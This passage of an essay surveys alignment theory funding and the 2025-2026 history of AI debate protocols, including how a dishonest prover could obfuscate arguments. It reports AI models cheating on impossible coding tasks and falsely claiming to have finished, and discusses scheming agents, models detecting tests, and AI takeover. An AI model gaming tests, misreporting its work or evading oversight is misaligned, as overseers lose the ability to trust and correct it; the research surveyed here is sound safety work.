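| John Duchi, with Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | The data needed to learn honest preferences | Probably theoretical | Duchi: mainly other fields |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Models' awareness of being tested | Empirical | Yes |

Two of the six are clearly theoretical and a third probably is. Three have leaders who had worked on the subject before. We can infer little from these six about the other 54. They are not a random sample, because AISI picked its three to show the range of the portfolio, and even in a random sample of six, a count of three would fit any true share from about 12 to 88 percent. Applicants had to name one area from AISI's list, so a breakdown of the awards by area would show how many are theoretical.

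AISI's list for economists, or the money attached to it, reached leading experts in two of the fields it names. Bergemann and Morris are among the founders of modern robust mechanism design, the study of incentives that work even when the designer knows little about the participants, and they have written some of the main work on information design. Part of their project is about "memory design". An AI system's owner can make it forget, which an employer cannot do with a person, and cross-examination in debate already relies on this.

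Van Roy plans to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. A good model would let others state and prove theorems, but building one is the kind of task theorists have the least reason to attempt without a grant.

Today's training methods produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a run will reach. Silverstein, a physicist, and Ganguli have a method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at scale and check whether it can steer training away from simple misaligned solutions towards more complex aligned ones. This is close to AISI's question about which training choices favour helpful over deceptive behaviour.

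LawZero's work is mostly engineering, but it draws on theory. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, as in a prover-verifier game. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. A further component tracks where information on the web came from and how much to trust it. The Tübingen project pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell that someone is testing them, which is an entirely experimental question.

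An early paper from the programme, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), is also experimental. It examines training models on texts about good behaviour after their general training and before their final training as assistants. The researchers acknowledge support from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The paper appeared in September, seven months after AISI announced the awards. Proofs often take longer than that, so it would not count against the theoretical projects if they had produced no comparable theorem by then.

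Two of the programme's seven advisers, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theoretical computer scientists, and both endorsed provable guarantees when they joined. Lincoln explained for the UK AI Security Institute that such guarantees suit a solution that "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training or an attacker may find failures that a test's designers did not think of.

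### What a prize, a grant and a workshop pay for

A prize pays for results, a grant for a plan and the time to carry it out, and a workshop for a few days of attention. The first two differ greatly in what they offer the average applicant:

| Scheme | Entries | Paid out | Average per entry | Awards per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's 2022 contest | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 | 28 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | about 2,700 | $9.9 million | $3,700 | 2 |
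| Alignment Project | over 800 | £27 million | £34,000 | 7 |

ARC's entrants had to do the work before they could win anything, and on average they earned roughly what an American postdoc makes in a week. That was enough for people who were already curious or hoped ARC would hire them, but a professor with other projects had little reason to spend a month on it. Applicants to the Alignment Project wrote about three pages before the first decision, and their average return was about 30 times higher.

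ARC offered $10,000 in prizes for its matrix problems and, when nobody solved them, paid $1,500 for partial work. A prize sponsor pays little if nobody succeeds, while a grant sponsor pays even if the research fails. Grants therefore suit the missing definitions on AISI's list better, because a theorist who spends a year on independence of evidence and shows that the obvious definitions fail has done work worth funding but would win few prizes.

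None of these figures shows how many people began to work on alignment because of the money. Some of Leike's graduate students may have planned the same thesis anyway, and Bengio was already building Scientist AI. AISI's Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its support, but applicants have an incentive to say theirs qualifies. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. A better test would be to compare, in two or three years, what the funded and unfunded applicants have published on alignment. The funded proposals were probably stronger, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the panel's cut-off. It would also have to leave out unfunded applicants who found the money elsewhere.

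Workshops are cheaper to run and harder to assess. A theorist might hear a talk in Berkeley in 2024, say nothing more about it, and prove something relevant in 2027. Organisers could at least ask each guest a year later whether they had started a project on the subject, and with whom. For the London meeting, the useful figure would be the number of Lean and complexity specialists who were new to safety when they came and were still working on it a year later.

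## 2025 to 2026: the prover-estimator debate theorem, its error and its successor

AISI's safety case sketch relied on a then-unpublished protocol. In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues released it as prover-estimator debate, with a theorem that it withstands obfuscated arguments. Other theorists later found an error in the theorem and repaired it. In October 2026 they replaced the protocol with a simpler one and proved that, within their model, no other protocol can do much better.

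### Betting against an estimate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the idea with code review. Finding a bug by reading a large program is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. In their protocol, a prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. In earlier protocols Bob had to choose which subclaim to dispute, so he needed to know where the flaw was. Here Alice chooses:

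1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely the answer is to be "yes". A random draw with that probability gives a provisional answer, and Alice wins a small starting prize if it agrees with hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote, turns the marks into a verdict on the claim.
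4. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is the size of the difference times the stake for that round.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's figure for it. In the last round a person judges the subclaim directly.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in the betting rounds. The stakes grow each round, so Bob loses more the longer he keeps up a lie.

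In the earlier example, Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. Bob can't tell which interval holds the factor, so he says that exactly one of the 1,000 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 99.9 percent but gives zero probability to all of them being true, which agrees with his view of the main claim.

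Alice cannot profit from this because she can't find the factor either. If she picks an interval at random and bets that 99.9 percent is too low, she gains 0.001 times the stake on 999 tries in 1,000 and loses 0.999 times the stake on the other, so on average she gains nothing.

Bob could also give this reply if the number really were prime. Alice would then gain 0.001 times the stake, which is far less than Bob saves by denying her claim at the start. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds when one of a thousand subclaims fails. The stability condition is meant to ensure this. In the corrected theorem, it limits the error in Bob's verdict to ρ times his largest error on a subclaim.

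### What the theorem guarantees

A debate with ρ = 4 and a single split shows how an honest Alice wins. The starting prize is 1/16, the stake on the split is 1/4, and the stake when the person judges is 1. Alice makes a true claim, but Bob gives it only a 60 percent chance of being true, which lowers her expected starting prize by 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025.

Alice says 60 percent is too low. If Bob now rates the subclaims honestly, the verdict is "true" and she gains 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. To keep the verdict at 60 percent, he has to be off by at least 0.1 on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, the person confirms it, and she again gains at least 0.1. Bob has saved 0.025 and lost at least 0.1, so he would have done better to rate the subclaims honestly.

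The completeness theorem generalises this. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and split every claim in a stable way, then over d rounds of splitting she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful.

The soundness theorem covers dishonest Alices. For every Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

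where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Instability can therefore make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a liar. There is one exception. Developers can make an argument stable by taking majority votes over many pieces of evidence. If the pieces share a source, the vote can settle on a wrong answer, and the protocol does not check for this.

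Developers could in principle tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, but they might need millions of debates to do so. With ρ = 4 and three splits, an Alice who is always right can expect a payoff of 1/256, or about 0.0039, and one who is right 90 percent of the time can expect at most about 0.0035. The last round of a single debate can change her payoff by a whole point, which is far more than the difference between these averages.

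To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. Whenever Alice could use a test to tell his probabilities from the correct answers, averaged over many questions, they adjust his probabilities so that the test fails. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. The final Bob is a modest program that repeats these adjustments and consults a copy of Alice at each step. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

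### The error in the definition of stability

Bob can state his probabilities one subclaim at a time, each depending on the randomly drawn outcomes of the earlier ones. The June 2025 version defined stability through these conditional probabilities. It required that the conclusion barely change when Bob's errors are small for every subclaim and every combination of earlier outcomes.

The 99 papers from the first section show that this leaves out correlation between Bob's errors. Suppose 66 of the papers support the claim, and Bob marks each of these correctly with a probability of at least 90 percent, whatever he drew for earlier papers. The probability that he fails to find a majority is then at most about 1 in 5,000. Suppose instead that, with a probability of 39 percent, he marks 17 of the 66 papers, chosen at random, as not supporting the claim, and otherwise marks all 66 correctly. Each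 paper still has a 90 percent chance of being marked correctly, but he now fails to find a majority 39 percent of the time.

The old definition gave no limit for this second Bob, because his probability for a paper can fall far below 90 percent once he has marked others as false. The completeness theorem has to hold against every Bob, including this one. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found the error and repaired the theorem by using marginal probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is its chance of being true, averaged over the possible truth values of the others. Alice now computes these from Bob's figures and picks the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

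Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their paper accordingly in July 2026:

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that must be nearly right | Each subclaim's, given the earlier draws | Each subclaim's overall |
| Effect on the conclusion if each is off by ε | Less than ε/2 | At most ρε |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest Alice's expected payoff | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
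| Exponential factor in Bob's size | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |

The June version required errors to shrink by half between the subclaims and the conclusion. No argument can guarantee this if Bob makes all his errors at once, so ρ is at least 1 whenever false subclaims could overturn the conclusion. With ten subclaims, the larger exponent multiplies the bound on Bob's size by about a thousand.

AISI had questioned the faulty part in its August 2025 list without knowing it was faulty. It noted that the definition took the subclaims one after another because this suited the proof method, and asked whether there was a better definition.

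### Debate with a sensitivity limit

The repaired stability condition limits an argument's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how many bits of an input one must read to check a function's value. In October 2026 Li and colleagues, including Chen, Xun and Brown-Cohen, built a new protocol on it. Alice no longer argues about Bob's probabilities. She states which subclaims are true and which are false, and Bob draws lots:

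1. Alice splits the claim and labels each subclaim true or false. If the agreed rule, applied to her labels, does not give her answer, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her labels. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
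4. After d splits, a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her label for it is right.

Bob gives every label a weight. Any set of labels that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the labels that meets this condition. Bob picks each label with probability proportional to its weight.

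Suppose Alice says two thirds of a large number of papers support her claim. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she labelled as supporting must change sides, which is a sixth of all the papers. Bob therefore spreads a total weight of 4 evenly over the supporting papers, so that any quarter of them weighs 1. The sensitivity is 4, and if the majority does not in fact support the claim, a paper picked at random from those she labelled as supporting is wrongly labelled at least a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong label is enough to overturn the majority, so each of the 50 labels needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

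The general argument has the same form. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting all her wrong labels would change the conclusion, so their weights sum to at least 1. The weights of all the labels sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same argument applies. After d rounds, the person finds a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

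An honest Alice wins every debate. The chance that a lie goes undetected in all of N debates is at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^N, which is less than e^(−N/ρ^d). Getting this bound below a fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the question, requires on the order of ρ^d log n debates.

The table applies this to a claim that rests on 99 papers, assuming each paper's verdict depends in the same way on 99 narrower claims and each of those on 99 more. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human answers, whereas each debate takes one.

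| Labels that support the claim, out of 99 | Sensitivity | Chance of picking a wrong label in one round | Debates needed for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | 51% | 34 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 268 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 11% | about 3,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | about 576,000 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice would lose immediately with 65 supporting papers, even if all her labels were right. She would have to find a different argument for her claim or abandon the claim. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural when people's fuzzy judgements decide the outcome, because one should distrust any conclusion that a single judgement can overturn.

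Obfuscation still works against a supervisor who can run only a few debates, but the supervisor can now calculate how many are needed to defeat it. In Barnes and Christiano's example, Alice repeatedly splits a false claim in two, to a depth of 20, and only one of about a million final claims is false. A claim is true only if both its halves are true, so each split has sensitivity 2, and ρ^d is 2²⁰, or about a million. A supervisor who can't run millions of debates can refuse arguments that deep. If Alice instead presents 1,000 intervals in one split, the sensitivity is 1,000 and she loses immediately.

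The guarantee also depends on a judge who never errs. Suppose the judge is wrong at random on one answer in a hundred. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of the 268 debates 93 percent of the time, so a supervisor could no longer reject her for a single loss. The supervisor could still tell whether Alice is honest from how often she loses, which would be about 1 percent of debates if she is honest and at least 2.7 percent if she lies, but that takes more debates. If the judge makes the same mistake every time a question comes up, running more debates doesn't help.

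### Why honesty is now a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, the proof tailors Bob's winning strategy to the dishonest Alice he faces. In the new protocol, Bob uses the same strategy against every Alice. He needs to see how the conclusion depends on the labels, but he doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or anything about the subject. For rules like majority voting, an ordinary program could play Bob, which would remove the need to train him and the risk that he withholds his best behaviour. Alice wins by labelling everything correctly, whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both players.

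The guarantee also changed from an average over questions to a worst case. Suppose an Alice trained with prover-estimator debate answers one question in a thousand wrongly. The soundness theorem only limits her average payoff, and this limit is just 0.1 percent lower than for an Alice who is always right. She therefore has little incentive to avoid errors on a few questions, which could be the most important ones. In the new protocol, she faces the full chance of being caught on each question she answers wrongly.

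Some of the old requirements remain. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and a split with low sensitivity must exist at every step. The protocol still does not cover answers that an AI system reaches through learned shortcuts, with no such sequence of splits behind them. The person or the agreed rule must also correctly determine whether a split is valid, meaning that the subclaims settle the claim.

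### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that a query count of order ρ^d is unavoidable if human judgement is a black box. This holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge as a single checker, and Alice's whole tree of splits is visible from the start. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − δ must still make at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d queries to the oracle. For three levels with 66 of 99 labels supporting each claim, 99 percent confidence requires at least 58 queries, and the protocol uses 268.

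The proof finds a set of answers that the checker rarely queries. With 66 supporting papers, some set of 17 receives at most 17/66 of the checker's queries on average, however it chooses them. Changing those 17 answers would make the conclusion false, but Alice could send the same messages, so the checker would notice only if it queried one of the 17. With several levels of splits, these fractions multiply, which gives 1/ρ^d. The argument assumes that each claim at the bottom of the tree corresponds to a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many claims.

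The bound holds for each tree, not just the hardest, so Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. But it covers the total of Bob's and the judge's queries, including Bob's predictions of what a person would say, which take no human time. With doubly-efficient debate, the judge could answer a single question while the two AI systems worked through all 970,000. The lower bound therefore applies to the total work, and human effort can be below it if the AI systems do more.

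Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the barrier. One is to drop the black-box assumption, and the other is to exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. They have no protocol for either.

### Proofs without an opponent

Bob's recipe requires so little knowledge that one could ask whether the supervisor needs a second AI system at all. Chen and colleagues had already worked on this question, in a paper from July 2026 whose first author, Liyan Chen, is not the Lijie Chen who found the error. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their most efficient protocol for robust computations has one prover and works as follows:

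1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question it puts to the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which it computes with a cryptographic hash function. After that it can't change an entry without breaking the hash function.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks those answers with the oracle.

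If the result stays correct when up to 1 percent of the answers are wrong, a lying prover must falsify more than 1 percent of them to change it. A verifier who checks 200 answers at random then misses the lie at most about 13 percent of the time. Checking 600 lowers that to about a quarter of a percent, whether the list has a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

A prover with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint, so Chen and colleagues use no cryptography in their protocols for that case. In these protocols, the verifier's running time grows with the length of the list times ε, and the number of queries grows with how many layers of questions depend on earlier answers.

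In the one-query protocol for low-degree oracles, the prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding the questions and the other the answers. The verifier picks a random point, queries the oracle on the first polynomial's value there, and checks that the reply equals the second polynomial's value. If the listed answers are wrong, the two sides of this check are different low-degree polynomials, which agree at few points, so the check almost certainly fails. However, the query is usually not a real question. The owner of a database can extend it mathematically to give values at such points, but a lawyer asked to judge clauses can't answer a query that corresponds to no clause.

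These protocols are still subject to the limit that Li and colleagues identified. A computation whose whole tree has a sensitivity of ρ^d can tolerate errors in at most about one answer in ρ^d, at least if its questions don't depend on earlier answers, so 1/ε is at least of the same order as ρ^d. The important difference from recursive debate is that Chen and colleagues require the prover to carry out a computation fixed in advance, down to the last question, while in recursive debate Alice chooses her splits as she goes and expands only one path. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues ask for a protocol that works when the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system on a task they don't know how to do.

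### AISI's ten debate subproblems, a year later

The table rates progress on each of the ten subproblems, counting only the three papers from 2026: the revised prover-estimator paper, the paper on the protocol with a sensitivity limit, and the paper on proofs with one prover. Other work may have addressed some of the subproblems marked as untouched.

| Subproblem on AISI's list | Status | Reason |
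|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove a factor from the estimator's size, or prove the bound tight | Reframed | The new protocol has no estimator, and its own cost has a nearly matching lower bound |
| 2. Bring back counterarguments and cross-examination | Partly answered | Bob again picks what to dispute and can object that a split is too sensitive, but he makes no arguments of his own |
| 3. Let the prover manage with less accurate probabilities | Reframed | Alice no longer estimates probabilities, but she still has to answer every subclaim |
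| 4. Settle whether the estimator needs an exponential-time algorithm, and find the right definition of stability | Partly answered | Marginal probabilities replaced the faulty definition, but the question about the algorithm is open |
| 5. Show that avoiding only intentional mistakes requires less stability | Untouched | None of the papers distinguishes intentional mistakes from accidental ones |
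| 6. Find theorems that turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones | Untouched | Chen and colleagues list a similar question as open |
| 7. Reach honesty in equilibrium with less computing power | Answered for black-box judgement | Bob needs only a short calculation per debate, and the lower bound shows how many queries are unavoidable |
| 8. Find a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking | Untouched | The theorems don't describe training |
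| 9. Let the estimator block questions that exploit human bias | Untouched | The person's answer still settles the last round |
| 10. Carry the results over to Bayesian forms of oversight | Untouched | None of the papers attempts it |

The new measure of sensitivity eases the worry behind the fifth subproblem. AISI observed that most real arguments have at least one critical step, such as restating the question correctly, where a mistake ruins everything after it. The June 2025 definition required errors to shrink, so such a step violated it. Under the new measure, a critical step adds only 1 to the sensitivity, though an argument with 40 of them is still too fragile. If a claim depends on a correct restatement and on a majority of 66 out of 99 papers, its sensitivity is 4.9 instead of 3.9, and Bob checks the restatement about one time in five.

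AISI's list deserves little credit for the progress on debate. Li and colleagues cite the prover-estimator paper but not the list. That paper came out two months before the list and already included the question of whether Bob's size had a matching lower bound. According to their acknowledgements, Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving supported Li, and an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. They had a theorem to test and could work with Brown-Cohen, one of its authors.

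The case for AISI's influence is stronger with Chen and colleagues, who acknowledge support from the Alignment Project. Yael Kalai, one of the three, co-invented the efficient interactive proofs that some of their protocols build on, so she is the kind of specialist the fund wanted to reach. They take the requirement that proofs must relativize from a post by AISI researchers. But according to their references, they consulted the post on 26 June 2025, a month before the fund opened, so they had probably already started on the question. Their question is not among the ten on debate. It fits AISI's entry on prover-verifier games, where the question is which problems allow provable guarantees. Their answer is computations that tolerate a few wrong answers and oracles with a simple algebraic form.

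## 2026: AI systems as solvers, and the list's authors in a new organisation

Irving joined AISI as a research director in 2024. Two years later he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving, for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment nonprofit. It launched as Sequent in June 2026 and is now called Resolution. Its seven founders are Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment.

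Resolution looks for principled reasons to expect that a system which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. Its founders want to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, and then move real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not hope to prove that neural networks will behave well. They know of no approach that is highly likely to work by itself, so they plan to pursue several at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory and the study of personas, the bundles of correlated traits that a model picks up from human writing.

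The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The unconditional part is about three times what the Alignment Project awarded to its 60 projects.

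In an interview recorded on 29 June for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving described AISI's approach as a bet on building up the field and Resolution's as a shift "more to the machines". He still wants mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment. Resolution would employ them and give them shared tools and a large budget for AI models, whereas AISI gave academics a problem and a grant.

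Speed is one reason for the change. AISI took more than six months to get from its list to its first grants. Resolution argues that if separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have time for very few exchanges. The founders also expect researchers in different areas to need each other's help often. For instance, a debate theorist needs a learning theorist to say which equilibria training can reach.

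Resolution does not plan to hire early-career researchers who would need much mentoring, and the founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start other groups. They intend to publish openly by default and to give some of the grant to researchers elsewhere.

### Who looks after the list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still runs the Alignment Project. In August 2026 it presented the project as its own, with the same coalition of funders, but named nobody as its head. Alex Holness-Tofts had led the project's strategy and operations before he helped found Resolution, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. AISI also still has an alignment team. In October it was advertising for someone to lead its work on modelling and reducing the risks from AI agents, though one vacancy is little evidence of whether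 the team still does theory.

In March the UK AI Security Institute was still promising future versions of the list, but none seems to have appeared. The list therefore still includes several questions for complexity theorists about the estimator in prover-estimator debate, although the October 2026 protocol has no estimator.

### Proofs as a filter

AI agents can now write code and run experiments with little help, so they can produce far more research than people can judge. The founders of Resolution think that the main difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress and that theory makes this easier. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A program can check a formal proof, which gives an AI system an exact signal of success. Models do best on tasks with such signals, so Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work.

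He also argues that experiments on today's models can miss what matters about stronger ones. When current models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, while people can keep up an argument for hours. Experiments with these models can't show how debate works between systems that never lose track of the argument, but a theorist can model such systems mathematically. Irving is also wary of assuming that good behaviour carries over to new tasks, because of his experience at DeepMind. Around 2022 his team there had a model, Sparrow, that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

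Theory and experiment together filter out bad methods better than either does alone. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 oversight methods, of which ten work. An experiment passes those ten and 5 percent of the bad ones, leaving about 60 methods, of which one in six works. If each method must also have a proof in some mathematical model, and all the good methods but only 5 percent of the remaining bad ones have one, two or three bad methods remain beside the ten good ones.

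This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the experiment and the mathematical model both rely on a judge who never errs, a method that fails with biased judges will pass both. The founders accept that their models will be simplified, so even a formal proof leaves something for experiments to test.

A proof that a method fails is also useful, because it can give developers a reason to slow down or look elsewhere. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate such results, as complexity theorists do. Their best-known theorems about P and NP include three that show why standard proof techniques cannot settle the question. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly so that they could speak freely about obstacles.

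### Two conjectures that fell in 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Seven points can give 12 such pairs if six of them form a regular hexagon with unit sides around the seventh. Erdős guessed in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. A polynomial map moves points by a formula that uses only addition and multiplication, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches area or volume near a point. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and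 subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it.

According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Levent Alpöge announced it on a Sunday, and somebody had checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up on Monday. Four months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

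Both conjectures had exact statements that mathematicians had agreed on for about 80 years. There is no public record of an AI system settling a problem from AISI's list, or proving or refuting the no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Entrants in ARC's 2026 estimation challenge could use AI models to write their code, but a better score doesn't settle a question. In June Irving said that nobody could yet prove that scalable oversight works, even in a toy model of a system with superhuman heuristics. The debate theorem that Li and colleagues published in October doesn't cover that case either.

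### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system sabotages it. Two of its four authors, Irving and Pfau, later founded Resolution. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

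People and AI systems both make mistakes in such work, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI systems to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

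Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of this in models from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Reviewers can catch such behaviour fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about later systems that do harder work.

Their other concern is correlated evidence. New abilities can connect results in ways that nobody had to consider before. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, the results in every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

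In most sciences, later work would expose these errors. Irving explained to 80,000 Hours why this may not happen in alignment. In his example, developers of superintelligent systems get capabilities wrong 20 percent of the time and alignment wrong equally often. A capability mistake produces a weak model, which they eventually notice and replace, but an alignment mistake could produce a system that takes over before they can correct anything.

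The paper lists proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, so its argument applies less to finding proofs than to deciding what a theorem implies for a real system. Resolution's founders cite the paper and say they are not confident that automation will work in time. One remedy the paper suggests is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. Developers would score the studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone.

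### Alignment problems in Lean

The same summer, a long-standing participant in an online AI safety forum tried to restate the field's open problems as statements that are either true or false. He worked with an AI model and wrote the results in Lean. For debate, he proved that the outcome matches the truth if both sides play perfectly and the judge is right about every basic claim. He also proved that a wrong judge can produce a wrong outcome.

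A critic read the code and found little of substance. A judge who can assess every basic claim can work out the answer without debaters. The theorem about wrong judges covered only one example, chosen so that the judge and the outcome were both wrong. Another theorem was named as if it were a general result about debate and the integrity of its judge, but the critic found only trivial inequalities between whole numbers, with variable names taken from debate.

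He conceded most of this, including that the name was misleading. He had also entered some of his main claims, the links between problems, as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. He meant them as hypotheses for others to examine.

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but not whether the definitions capture the intended concept. If somebody defines an "aligned" program as one that stops within ten steps, Lean will accept proofs that many programs are aligned. Mathematicians could trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they already agreed on the statement of the hypothesis and could check that the code matched it. Most alignment problems have no agreed statement to compare the code with.

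The attempt was still somewhat useful, because writing corrigibility as a proposition forced him to separate whether a system keeps accepting correction from whether the process people use to correct it stays free of the system's influence. The critic agreed that a proposition that really captured an alignment problem could be important, because other researchers could then work on it.

### What becomes scarce

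If AI systems make problems easier to solve, they can start on the five or so subproblems on AISI's complexity list that are already precise enough to prove or refute. The other 29 first need a definition or a model, and people will have to check that it fits the original concern.

Vague wording will also cause more trouble when AI systems are the solvers. AISI asks for a natural class of functions that is defendable but not learnable. An AI system could return hundreds of contrived classes, and somebody would have to read them. It might also prove ARC's no-coincidence conjecture with a verifier whose advice strings explain nothing, a possibility that ARC has warned about. Problem lists would therefore need to describe answers that would miss the point, much as ARC did when it published its failed drafts.

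AI systems could also help with this by looking for trivial ways to satisfy a proposed definition. The faulty definition of stability in the June 2025 debate paper went uncorrected there for about a year, though anyone who had tried to write the proof in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty step. Irving imagines a similar division of labour, in which people invent definitions and machines look for proofs, counterexamples and numerical evidence.

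One definition he would like is a simple mathematical model of training, in which a language model learns from human text, generates new data, trains on that data and repeats. Researchers could test it against known effects. In one, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. In another, a model with a preference for owls passed it on to a second model through training data containing only numbers.

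Buzzard gives some support to the view that the ability to pose good problems will stay scarce. He told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at posing problems, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. But he also thought in July that AI systems could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, and by November Alpöge and Claude had produced a proof of 17 million lines. Irving expects progress on work that depends on judgement to lag progress on tasks that a program can check, but not by years, so the scarcity may be brief.

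Others doubt that theorems will help much with a problem so hard to specify. Irving says the big AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them, and he accepts that they may be right. Aaronson guesses that writing down the goal is about 90 percent of the problem. If so, even a perfect solver would help with only the remaining tenth. Resolution's plan depends on the missing definitions being fairly simple ones that few people have looked for. Irving says the outlook is "very rough" if they need decades of deep theory.
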